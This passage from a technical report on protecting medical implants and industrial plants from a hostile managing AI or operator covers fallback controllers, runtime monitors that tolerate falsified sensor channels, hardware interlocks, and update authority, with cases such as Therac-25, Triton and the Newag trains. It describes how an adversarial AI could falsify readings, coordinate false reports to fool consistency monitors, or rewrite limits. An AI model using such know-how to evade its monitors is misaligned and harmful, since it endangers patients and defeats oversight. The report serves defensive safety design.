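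Pilots can turn the fallback off, which helped them trust it. A patient or clinician may need the same option. The managing AI must not have it, and neither should the operator acting remotely.

The condition for returning control to the main controller also needs care. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the state looks safe, while a latched one waits for a further condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time to ensure that the fallback controller has stabilised the system first. That is enough for a main controller that makes occasional mistakes, but a hostile one would get another attempt after every wait. A designer could allow automatic return after the first switch to the fallback each day, and require approval from someone independent of the operator after any later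 switch.

### Shields and barrier functions

Two related methods come up often in research on AI control. Shielded reinforcement learning places a similar safeguard around a system that learns by trial and error, so that it cannot take unsafe actions even during training. A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter permits only commands that satisfy

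dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. When a command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that obeys it, so the main controller keeps most of its influence.

Hobbs and colleagues say that filters avoid the abrupt changes of a switch, but Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can turn on and off repeatedly near the edge of the safe region and wear out the actuator. A filter may also have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every cycle, with no firm bound on how long that takes. For a small implant with a few well-understood states, a switch is easier to check.

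### What each device should fall back to

In their 1995 design, Sha and colleagues make the safety controller optional and include it for equipment that is not fail-safe, meaning it can cause damage when it fails. Many implants are in this category because, unlike a factory press, they cannot simply stop.

| Device | What the fallback controller does | Cost of staying there |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Pauses while too much insulin is active, then gives a steady background dose | High glucose after meals |
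| Pacemaker | Paces at a fixed, moderate rate | Heart rate does not rise with exercise |
| Brain stimulator | Gives constant stimulation at settings a clinician approved | Poorer control of symptoms, or more side effects |
| Spinal cord stimulator for pain | Constant approved settings, or off | Pain may return |
| Hospital infusion pump | Depends on the drug: stops a painkiller, continues a drug that supports blood pressure | Pain, or a dose that no longer fits |
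| Factory press | Stops | Lost production |

Some commercial insulin pumps already have a partial local fallback, which gives a background dose when sensor readings stop. But after an overdose, a background dose adds insulin to a body that already has too much, so the fallback controller needs the pump's own record of recent deliveries to decide when to pause delivery. It must also resume in time to prevent ketoacidosis.

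A pacemaker's fallback mode must keep pacing, as Abbott's back-up mode does during a firmware update. A simple fallback that senses the patient's heartbeats can mistake electrical noise for a beat and withhold a pulse the patient needs. One that paces without sensing avoids those pauses, but its pulses may compete with natural beats and occasionally trigger a dangerous rhythm. The deaths linked to Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, which could pause pacing, are a reason to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main controller.

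Switching off a brain stimulator can be dangerous, though it looks harmless. When stimulation for Parkinson's disease stops, tremor can return within minutes and stiffness over the following hours. Some long-treated patients have developed extreme rigidity and high fever after suddenly losing stimulation, a withdrawal reaction that can be fatal and that drugs may not control. The sensible fallback for an adaptive stimulator is therefore conventional constant stimulation. A patient may still need a way to turn stimulation off quickly if it is causing harm.

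Every fallback in the table relies on stored numbers, such as a background rate or a pulse strength. If the managing AI can edit those numbers, the fallback controller will run on settings the AI chose. A rate that the device calculates from recent treatment has a similar weakness, because it will reflect any dosing errors in that treatment. A clinician should set the fallback values in person, and the device should store them where neither the managing AI nor a remote command can change them.

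### When the measurements may be false

The monitor can only act on the measurements it receives. Accounts of runtime assurance usually assume that the monitor knows the true state, or that its errors are random and occur at a known rate. A managing AI that passes sensor readings to the device can violate this assumption by altering them, which requires no unauthorized access. Outsiders may also be able to falsify a device's inputs. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 medical devices that use machine learning and judged 11 of them susceptible to false input data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

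In October 2026, Al-Eryani proved how many falsified channels (streams of measurements) a monitor can withstand. The theorem concerns a monitor that interrupts the main controller only once the state has left the trigger set. When an adversary can falsify q channels, such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the rest still determine whatever matters for safety. The proof assumes exact measurements and an instant switch.

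For n identical sensors, at least one must remain after the removal of 2q, so

n ≥ 2q + 1

A set of three identical glucose sensors can tolerate false readings from one sensor, because the two correct readings outvote it. A single sensor or a pair cannot tolerate any. With a pair, a monitor that receives readings of 60 and 120 cannot tell which is false. If two of four sensors give false readings, the vote may be tied.

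The factor of two arises because two different situations can produce the same measurements. Either q of the channels are wrong and the patient is in danger, or a different q are wrong and the patient is fine. If the remaining channels are consistent with both possibilities, no amount of computing or training data will let the monitor tell them apart. It must then risk either missing a real danger or interrupting a controller that is doing nothing wrong.

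Al-Eryani simulated this on a mobile phone network in which an AI controller balances traffic between six cells arranged in a ring. Phones influence six of the measurement channels, and the base stations compute two more internally. The network tolerates one false channel, but the adversary falsified two. The outcome depended on how each monitor handled the ambiguity.

| Monitor's rule | Highest overload (safe limit = 1) | Handed over control |
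|---|---|---|
| Accept one explanation that fits, which the adversary can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fit all the readings as closely as possible | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Act on the worst state that fits the readings | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Switch as soon as the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Act on the worst state, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18, too late |

The best of these rules is to act on the worst state that fits. It keeps the network safe as long as the adversary controls no more channels than the designer assumed, and it interrupts the AI later than the most cautious rule. The last row shows the same rule without the allowance for delay. An insulin delivery monitor could fail the same way if it treated a lagging glucose reading as current.

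### Measurements the AI cannot touch

Trusted channels made the largest difference in Al-Eryani's study. A third counter inside the base stations was enough to determine the state of the whole network without any data from phones. The network then tolerated two false channels if any channel might be false, or all six phone channels if only those might be false. Two trusted counters were not enough, and the number of false channels the network could tolerate stayed at one.

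For an insulin pump, the equivalent is a glucose sensor that reports directly to the pump, so no phone or cloud service can alter the reading. One such sensor is more useful than two that report through the managing AI's app. The pump can also rely on its own clock and its count of the insulin it has delivered, provided that no command can rewrite them. A pacemaker already has a direct connection, because its electrodes run straight from the heart to the device.

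Designers can also reduce what the monitor needs to know. When Al-Eryani defined safety by the load on one important cell, the original network tolerated two false channels. It tolerated three when the limit applied to the total load. A pump's monitor could similarly check whether glucose is heading for a dangerous low and leave finer treatment decisions to the managing AI. However, the best places for trusted sensors are hard to guess. In the ring, two adjacent trusted counters worked better than two on opposite sides, but a different layout could reverse that result.

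A monitor that reads only the AI's own messages cannot tolerate even one false channel. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents on how well their reports agreed. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an adversary gave all five the same false picture, no score fell below 0.48, and the overload reached 35 times the safe limit. Asking a second AI to review the managing AI's explanations has the same weakness if both AIs rely on the same readings.

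Even with a good monitor, an adversarial managing AI can force a switch to the fallback controller at any time by pushing the patient to the edge of the trigger set. This is much better than an undetected overdose, but a patient could spend weeks on the fallback. The fallback therefore has to be tolerable for as long as it takes to reach a clinic, and the device should alert the patient and the clinic each time it switches.

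The fallback controller can also be too weak. In another simulation, the adversary sent real extra traffic through one cell without falsifying any data. The network stayed safe with two additional connections per period but failed with five, even though the monitor measured the true load throughout. An insulin pump's fallback becomes too weak early, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. Its monitor therefore has to intervene when a dose is commanded, before the pump delivers it.

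### From a phone network to a patient

The figures above come from a simplified linear model of a small network and do not transfer to a human body, so a designer has to redo the calculation for each device. The argument about rival explanations still applies, because it holds for any monitor that must infer a state from measurements that someone may have falsified.

Real measurements also contain noise. For a monitor that acts on the worst state that fits, Al-Eryani gives a condition for leaving the AI in control during normal operation:

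τ − τ₀ ≥ 2v / γ

Here τ is the level at which the monitor switches, τ₀ is the highest level at which the AI should still be allowed to run, v is the largest noise, and γ measures how clearly a change shows in the remaining channels after any 2q channels are removed. If the condition fails, the monitor stays safe but interrupts the AI unnecessarily. In one example, with γ at 0.913 and a gap of 0.10 between the two levels, the condition holds for noise up to about 0.046. If an adversary controls the only glucose sensor, removing it leaves no channel to show a change, so γ is zero. A monitor that relied on that sensor alone could guarantee safety only by keeping the pump on its fallback permanently.

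Uncertainty hampers the adversary too. The attack in the theorem requires an exact model of the system, and a 1% error in the adversary's model exposed the attack in 92% of trials. Nobody can predict a person's glucose to within 1%, so a perfectly hidden attack on a patient would probably be harder. But the monitor can't predict glucose that precisely either, so it must accept wide variation as normal, which makes a false reading more likely to go undetected.

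Al-Eryani also assumes that the adversary falsifies the same channels throughout. An adversary that changes which channels it falsifies over time can defeat some monitors that would otherwise work, so a designer should count every channel the managing AI could ever reach.

### Monitors for automated insulin delivery

Researchers have built runtime monitors for the artificial pancreas, another name for closed-loop insulin delivery. Zhou and Ahmed (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote formal rules for when an action is unsafe in a given context, then adjusted the rules to each patient using data from faulty runs. They tested the result in simulation on two closed-loop systems. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of hazards that the monitor catches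 (R):

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

The monitor scored up to 1.4 times as high as the simpler monitors in the comparison, with fewer false alarms and missed hazards. But it mitigated hazards only 54% of the time. One possible reason is that a correct warning may still come after the patient has received too much insulin.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later system, detected hazards better. It combines medical safety rules with machine learning to forecast hazards and choose a corrective dose. Zhou and colleagues report a low false alarm rate and no missed hazards in tests on two closed-loop testbeds and two sets of real patient data. This is the most encouraging result for insulin, and it covers malicious attacks on the controller as well as accidental faults. But a managing AI that knows the monitor's design could look for harmful patterns that the tests did not include. Machine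 learning also makes the monitor harder to verify, which weakens the main argument for Simplex. A designer could use the learned forecast for early warnings and let a fixed rule decide when to switch to the fallback.

In a device that makes 288 decisions a day, a false alarm rate of 1% per decision would mean about three false alarms every day. A rate of 0.1% would mean about two a week, which many wearers might accept if each one caused only a short time on a background dose.

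Unannounced meals are an obvious source of such errors, because glucose then departs from the monitor's predictions. Ngabonziza and colleagues convert recent glucose and insulin data into an image and train a classifier to recognise a meal that the wearer did not report. They note that a fault in the controller or pump can produce the same pattern of food without enough insulin, so the method might also help to detect a managing AI that withholds insulin. It uses data from two hours after a meal, which is too slow to prevent an overdose but could catch a prolonged shortage. The evidence is thin so far, as the study's 1,555 meal images came from only 55 snacks eaten by five people.

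### A monitor for a hospital ward

*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a monitor for a whole ward. A clinical pathway is a written plan of care that sets out medicines, measurements and target ranges over time. The proposal turns this plan into rules that software can check while an assistive robot and wearable sensors look after the patient.

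Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. Systolic pressure should stay between 110 and 140 mmHg, and each pill should lower it within one to three hours. If the patient takes a pill at time t, the rule requires a fall in pressure at some time t′ with

t + 1 h ≤ t′ ≤ t + 3 h

The monitor sorts alerts into problems with the patient, equipment failures and possible tampering. In a hypothetical example, the dispenser records an unscheduled pill at 21:02. The entry brings the day's total over the limit, and pressure does not fall afterwards, so the monitor flags possible tampering. The robot then alerts a clinician and locks the dispenser.

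Checking a claimed treatment against its effect on the body is a good way to catch false records, because an adversary then has to falsify two measurements so that they agree. The robot's camera also checks the wearable sensors. The weakness is the delay. The blood pressure rule cannot confirm a problem until three hours after the pill, and a patient who has received too much insulin may need treatment sooner.

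The design is a concept that no hospital has deployed, and the example day is an illustration, not a trial. The design also only partly addresses the problem of a hostile operator. The robot cannot change the rules it enforces, which protects them from an AI on the robot. But a server translates the clinician's plan into those rules and sends them to the robot at the start of each session, so whoever controls that server can change what the monitor counts as safe.

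## Hardware interlocks and separate safety systems

Anyone who can rewrite a software monitor can change its safety criteria. A hardware interlock avoids this weakness because no command can alter a spring, a switch or a fixed circuit. Refineries and factories also use safety instrumented systems, which are separate sets of sensors, controllers and valves that shut equipment down in an emergency. Either protects against a managing AI only if it is independent of that AI.

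### What makes an interlock independent

A pressure relief valve on a boiler is fully independent. A spring with force F holds a disc of area A shut, and steam pushes the disc open when the pressure exceeds

p = F / A

A boiler safety valve held shut by a force of 1,000 newtons on a disc of 5 square centimetres opens at a pressure of 20 bar. The steam opens the valve directly, without electricity or a computer. An AI managing the boiler could turn the burner to full power, but it could not hold the valve shut.

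An electronic interlock needs several separate parts to be as independent as the valve.

| Part | What independence requires | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its own sensor, with a direct connection | One false reading misleads the controller and the interlock together |
| Power | Its own supply, and a safe state if that supply fails | The AI disables the interlock by cutting the shared supply |
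| Logic | A rule fixed in wiring or in a chip that nobody can reprogram | One fault or update changes the controller and the interlock together |
| Path to the actuator | A direct connection, such as a switch in the motor's power line | The interlock requests a stop and the main controller ignores it |
| Software access | None, even for settings and maintenance | A valid command raises the threshold or turns the interlock off |

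Where the AI does not need a function at all, designers can simply leave it unconnected, as the Duke laboratory did with its oven.

### Physical limits inside an implant

An implant has no room for a relief valve, but a few small components can do a similar job. A fixed resistor between the pulse circuit and the electrode limits the current:

I = V / (Rₛ + Rₜ)

V is the voltage, Rₛ is the resistor's resistance and Rₜ is the tissue's resistance. With 10 volts and a 1,000-ohm resistor, the current cannot exceed 10 milliamps, even if the tissue has no resistance. The calculation has to use the highest voltage the circuit can physically produce, because software often selects the working voltage.

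Many pacemakers and nerve stimulators also have an output capacitor in the same position. A steady current through the body causes chemical reactions that damage tissue and corrode the electrode. A capacitor lets a short pulse through, then charges up and blocks the current. The most charge that one pulse can deliver is

Q = C · V

A 10-microfarad capacitor at 5 volts limits each pulse to 50 microcoulombs of charge, even if faulty software leaves the output switched on. It does not limit the number of pulses, so pacemakers have a separate runaway-protection circuit, which on many models limits the rate to around 200 pulses a minute. That rate could still harm a frail patient if it continued, so the circuit prevents only the worst case. A designer should also check whether any command can lift the limit.

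Some implanted drug pumps control flow by physical means alone. Gas pressure pushes the drug through a narrow tube, and the tube's dimensions determine the flow rate. A clinician changes the dose by refilling the pump with a different concentration. A managing AI cannot change the flow rate, but the pump also cannot adapt to the patient.

All these components prevent too much treatment. A pacemaker can guard against too little treatment with a simple timing circuit that sends a pulse whenever the main circuit has gone too long without sending one.

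### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, government records and other documents.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. The beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of place, it hit the patient directly.

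An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one person had written over several years. Switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, which decided whether to turn the beam on, so the position check depended on the computer.

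In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and corrected it within eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the software kept some of the X-ray settings. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the beam came on again. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The patient died five months later. In April, the same error gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

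The displayed dose was low because the beam had overwhelmed the machine's radiation sensors. An interlock's sensor must therefore keep working at levels far above those in normal use.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used the machine. The students' unusual corrections at the keyboard triggered the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so no patient was at risk. The Therac-25 lacked this interlock, and few accidents allow such a direct comparison of the same error with and without one.

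AECL tried to fix the faults one at a time. After the second accident, it blamed a switch, modified the switch, and said safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent turntable interlock in November 1985, but AECL did not install one, and four more overdoses followed. A different software fault caused the last one. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA then concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe. The eventual fixes included a separate sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

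These overdoses were accidental, but the new circuit would respond the same way to a hostile command because it measures the beam. The circuit would not stop a controller from ordering too many normal treatments, so the machine would still need limits on the commands it accepts.

In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) found that software still often replaces hardware protection in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. A designer who buys a part described as an interlock should therefore check how software can affect it.

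### Triton

Until the 1980s, industrial safety systems used relays, which are electrically operated switches. Many engineers distrusted programmable controllers for this work, partly because they feared that software faults could stay hidden for years and thought software was too easy to change (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Programmable safety controllers became common anyway because they can report their own faults, handle large plants and support remote operation.

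In 2017, attackers exploited that ease of change at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, which E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies as Petro Rabigh. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers got into the plant's office network and moved through its control network to the safety system. There they installed the Triton malware on Schneider Electric safety controllers, giving them complete remote control of the system meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

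The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the attackers designed Triton to make the safety system unsafe while it appeared to work normally. A failure could have injured anyone nearby, and the refinery's work involved sulphur (Fortune, 2022). The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of the institute's employees, though an indictment is only an allegation.

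The Triton malware caused no disaster because its bugs led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down automatically. The indictment describes two such shutdowns. The design deserves some credit for putting the controllers in a safe state when something looked wrong. But the outcome depended on the attackers' mistake, so it is weak evidence of how the plant would have fared against working malware. The example is also less reassuring for implants, because many of them cannot simply stop.

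The safety system was separate from the plant's ordinary controls, but it was reachable over a network and its software could be changed remotely, so it failed the last test in the table of independence. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, one-way gateways for any data they must send out, and regular checks of the physical keys that put controllers into programming mode. These measures are effective against outsiders, but a hostile operator may own the keys and the gateway. Someone independent should therefore hold the keys, or the critical limits should not be programmable.

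### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail. A safety function is one complete protective action, such as measuring pressure and closing a valve. A demand is an event that requires the function to act. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The standard uses one measure for functions that face no more than about one demand a year and another for those that face more. The figures below are Lundteigen's, converted from failures per hour into years.

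| Level | Low demand: share of demands on which it fails | High demand: one dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For a low-demand function, the calculation is

failures per year = demands per year × chance of failure on each demand

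A function that fails on 1 demand in 100 and faces one demand a year fails 0.01 times a year, or about once a century. A managing AI might be able to create a demand every day, for example by repeatedly pushing the pressure up to the trip point. The same figure then gives

365 × 0.01 = 3.65 failures a year

Getting back to one failure a century would require the function to fail on no more than about 1 in 36,500 demands. That rate is in the SIL 4 range, which some industries exclude because they consider such functions unrealistic to build and maintain.

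The low-demand rating no longer applies at that rate, because it depends on regular tests that find a broken part before anyone needs it. Suppose a function breaks down once in 50 years on average and an engineer tests it every year. A breakdown lasts about six months before a test finds it, so the function is out of order 1% of the time:

0.02 breakdowns a year × 0.5 years = 0.01

With daily demands, a broken function would miss about 183 before the yearly test, for a long-run average of 3.65 missed demands a year. In practice, the first missed demand would probably reveal the fault by causing an accident. If engineers then repaired the function, accidents would happen as often as breakdowns, or once every 50 years. The yearly test would add almost no protection, because a demand would nearly always come first. This is why the standard rates high-demand functions by their failures per hour.

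Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, calculate that if a designer keeps the low-demand measure, the 20 demands a year in their example would require about 36 tests a year. They consider this unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves would wear out the equipment.

### Why an adversary breaks the calculation

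These figures describe parts that fail at random, but an adversary can choose the timing and type of each demand. Suppose a function fails on 1 in 100 ordinary demands because its design cannot handle one particular situation. A managing AI that discovers this weakness can create that situation every day, and the function will fail each time. The AI could also check the maintenance records and wait for a day when the function is out of service for repair.

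Calculations for several layers of protection have the same problem. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a drum that collects waste gas. An electronic function opens the outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure if the electronics fail. With two demands a year and a limit of one accident in 10,000 years, they calculate that the electronic function may fail on 1 demand in 200. This implies a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the mechanical device:

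2 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An operator who disables the electronic function raises the expected rate from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 50 years. The mechanical device still works, because no command can reach it. A designer protecting against a hostile controller should count only the layers the controller cannot disable.

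The ratings also leave out some kinds of failure. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors and estimated a one in a hundred billion chance that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner warn against relying on such figures, because the parts of a problem that are hard to quantify may matter more than the rest.

Leveson argues that engineers can make decisions without probabilities, though many engineers say they cannot. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began, but lost none covered by the programme in the following 54 years. Other improvements may have contributed, but the record shows that a strict safety programme can do without predicted failure rates.

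Designers still need ratings for ordinary breakdowns, since a relief valve can stick without anyone attacking it. For an authorised controller, checking each part in the table of independence gives more useful evidence. Ideally, the person checking would try to alter the interlock using every permission the operator has.

Such a check is much easier when the interlock's logic is simple. According to Lundteigen, the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, partly because nobody can specify or verify a trained model as fully as conventional software. Work on a new standard may change that. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

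### Magnets as a physical override

Most pacemakers and defibrillators contain a sensor that detects a strong magnet on the skin above the implant. Clinicians use this magnet response during surgery and in emergencies, when they may not have the right programmer. It needs no password or network connection, so it could also help when the managing AI or the operator is the problem.

A magnet held over a pacemaker usually makes it pace at a fixed rate, regardless of what it senses from the heart. This helps if electrical noise or a harmful sensing setting is making the pacemaker withhold pulses. A magnet held over a defibrillator usually stops it from detecting dangerous rhythms, and therefore from delivering shocks, but leaves pacing unchanged, so it does not restore missing pacing. The magnet can end a series of unnecessary shocks, but it leaves the patient unprotected from a real dangerous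 rhythm while it is in place, so clinicians keep an external defibrillator ready.

The response differs between manufacturers. The table gives typical behaviour, but individual models vary and clinicians have to check the manual.

| Manufacturer | Pacemaker rate with a new battery, and when replacement is due | Can a setting change the pacemaker's response? | Defibrillator response |
|---|---|---|---|
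| Abbott | About 100, falling to about 85 beats a minute | Yes | Suspends shocks; a setting can turn this off |
| BIOTRONIK | 90, falling to 80; in the standard setting, fixed pacing lasts ten beats | Yes | Suspends shocks for up to eight hours |
| Boston Scientific | 100, falling to 85 | Yes | Suspends shocks; a setting can turn this off |
| Medtronic | 85, falling to 65 | Usually no | Suspends shocks while the magnet is in place |

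Some devices have no magnet response, including Medtronic's Micra, a capsule-sized pacemaker that sits inside the heart. Some vagus nerve stimulators, which treat epilepsy, have a simpler magnet response that lets patients stop stimulation by holding a magnet over the implant.

A magnet response that a setting can turn off is not an independent interlock, because anyone with authority over the settings can remove it. Even a response without such a setting usually depends on firmware. In most modern devices, the sensor signals the processor, which changes the pacing mode, so a firmware update could change what the magnet does. The magnet may also correct only the timing of the pulses, leaving their strength at whatever the current settings specify.

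In a stronger design, the magnet would directly connect a separate pacing circuit with its own fixed rate and strength. This would make the magnet a real override, though the circuit would take up some space and use some power.

A magnet is also easy for other people to use. A stranger would have to be very close, which makes a large-scale attack impractical, but some phones and headphones contain magnets strong enough to trigger the response by accident. A short period of fixed pacing from a pacemaker is usually harmless, but a defibrillator could leave the patient unprotected, so it should sound an alert when it detects a magnet, as several models do.

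### What interlocks cost

Extra circuits use power even if they never act. A pacemaker that runs for ten years on a 1 ampere-hour battery draws about 11.4 microamps on average. Adding an interlock that continuously draws 1 microamp would shorten the battery's life to about 9.2 years, so the patient would need replacement surgery almost ten months earlier. A resistor or capacitor needs no supply of its own, but a resistor wastes some of the energy in every pulse. If it has the same resistance as the tissue, half the energy heats the resistor.

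Space is a more serious limit in the smallest devices. A conventional pacemaker has a volume of roughly ten cubic centimetres, while a Micra has less than one. A separate sensor, power supply and pacing circuit might fit in a conventional pacemaker but not in a Micra.

False trips are another cost. If a refinery's safety system shuts it down for no reason, the owner loses production. In an implant, a false trip takes away treatment. Frequent stops also change how people behave. At one clinic, the Therac-25 reported about 40 low dose rates on some days, and an operator in another case testified to having become insensitive to malfunctions, according to Leveson and Turner. An interlock can reduce false trips by acting only when two of its three sensors agree. If each sensor has a 10% chance of a false trip in a year, and all the false trips happened at the same moment, the chance that at least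 two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The actual chance is much lower, because false trips rarely happen at the same time. But three sensors take up more space, and the interlock will miss a real danger if two of them fail.

A fixed limit can also block useful treatment. A pacemaker that physically could not exceed 120 beats a minute would protect a frail patient well but leave a younger one breathless during exercise. If the manufacturer sells one model to both, the limit has to be high enough for the younger patient, which makes it too high to protect the frail one well, just as an insulin cap high enough for adults is too high for toddlers. The frail patient then has to rely on personal command limits and the local fallback.

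A surgeon could reduce this problem by setting a hardware limit for each patient during the operation, using a fuse that cannot be restored once blown. No later command or update could override the limit. But if the patient's needs changed, raising the limit would require another operation. The managing AI must also be unable to blow the fuse, because a limit set far too low would deprive the patient of treatment for as long as the implant stayed in the body.

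## Updates, keys and remote access held by the manufacturer or operator

Nobody can restore a blown fuse, but most limits in today's devices are numbers in rewritable memory. Whoever has update authority can change those numbers. Suppose a pump delivers a dose d only if

d ≤ L

A controller that can also change the limit L can raise it and then send a dose above the old limit, and the pump will accept both commands as valid. The limit still restrains the wearer, the clinic and strangers, but it does not restrain the controller, where it was most needed. The other software safeguards have the same weakness, because new firmware can leave out the fallback controller and a changed setting can move the point at which the runtime monitor switches to it.

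Update authority often extends beyond the company that signs a device's firmware. With a pump, for example, anyone who can use the company's signing server or replace the key that the pump checks signatures against also has that authority. Regulators may have approved some changes in advance, so a company can make them without a new review.

A designer can trace update authority by asking who can change each limit, then who can change that party's permissions, and so on until the answer is a physical requirement, such as holding a wand over the patient's chest. If the last answer is instead a server that the managing AI can reach, the designer should assume that the AI has update authority too.

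### Ways to restrain an update

| Safeguard | Effect on an authorised controller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | None | Someone must protect a key for many years |
| Rollback protection | Very little | Can block a return to the last good version |
| Two-party approval | Strong, if the approvers are independent | Delay, and an approver may close down |
| Check and limit in read-only memory | Strong | Mistakes are permanent |
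| Consent at the device | Weak, unless the patient can see what changes | Patients tire of requests |
| Physical presence | Slows the spread of a harmful update | Clinic visits and late fixes |
| Independent logs | Evidence afterwards | Storage and privacy |

Signed updates are the usual starting point. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint H(f) of the firmware file f and signs it with a private key, which produces a signature s. The device holds the matching public key P and installs the file only if

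Verify(P, H(f), s) = true

As with authenticated commands, this check keeps strangers out, but a hostile manufacturer passes every time.

Rollback protection prevents a device from installing firmware older than the version it already has. Without it, an attacker could reinstall an old, validly signed version with a known weakness. But a manufacturer can give harmful firmware a higher version number, and rollback protection then prevents the clinic from returning to the version that worked. One solution is to keep a copy of the fallback controller in read-only memory, where a clinician can start it in person.

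With two-party approval, the device requires signatures from two organisations, such as the manufacturer and a test laboratory. If each has a 1% chance of approving a harmful update, and they fail independently, the chance that both approve it is 0.01%. But organisations also close or lose their keys. If each has a 10% chance of being unable to sign when patients need an urgent fix, the chance that a signature is missing is

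1 − 0.9² = 19%

Accepting any two of three signatures cuts this to 2.8%, while the chance of a harmful approval rises only to about 0.03%. These figures assume that the approvers make errors independently. Two laboratories that review code with the same AI model may miss the same flaw. Each approver should also be able to rebuild the firmware from its source code and get an identical file. Otherwise, it can't confirm that the update was built from the code it reviewed.

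A limit stored in read-only memory is harder to defeat only if the check that enforces it can't be replaced either, because new firmware could otherwise ignore the limit. The check therefore has to sit in read-only memory or a fixed circuit, between the replaceable software and the actuator. It should be short enough to test thoroughly before it is made permanent.

Requiring consent at the device lets a patient refuse an update, usually by not pressing a button. But the patient relies on the manufacturer's description of the update, and few people would refuse something labelled as a security fix. Consent works better when the pump's fixed code generates a narrow question, such as whether to raise the maximum dose from 4 units to 20.

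Requiring updates to be done in person mainly slows the spread of a harmful one. At three minutes each, updating the 465,000 pacemakers in Abbott's 2017 recall would take 23,250 hours of clinic time. If a harmful update had visible effects, doctors would probably notice them long before the last patient received it.

Independent logs help investigators afterwards. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

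hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new event. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so a regulator or patient group with a recent copy can detect whether the operator has altered past entries. Replacement firmware could still record false events once it is running, so read-only start-up code should log each update before the new firmware runs.

### The Newag trains

The best-known accusation that a manufacturer used its software against a customer concerns the Impuls, a regional train made by the Polish company Newag. After SPS, an independent workshop, serviced several of these trains, they would not start. RAILTARGET reports that a working train stopped when staff coupled it to one of the trains stuck in the workshop. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a different workshop, in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway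 had to change its timetable, and SPS faced penalties of several thousand złoty a day.

SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who analysed the software and got the trains running. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that they found the software had disabled trains because an independent workshop had worked on them. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings credible.

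Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET notes that the 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag* reports that the company denied any sabotage and called the allegations slander and part of a campaign by competitors. Newag also demanded that the repaired trains leave service on safety grounds. Railway Technology quotes Dragon Sector's reply that all the trains still ran on their original software and that nobody could update them remotely. Newag later stated in a copyright suit that the researchers had installed no modified software, which weakens its safety argument.

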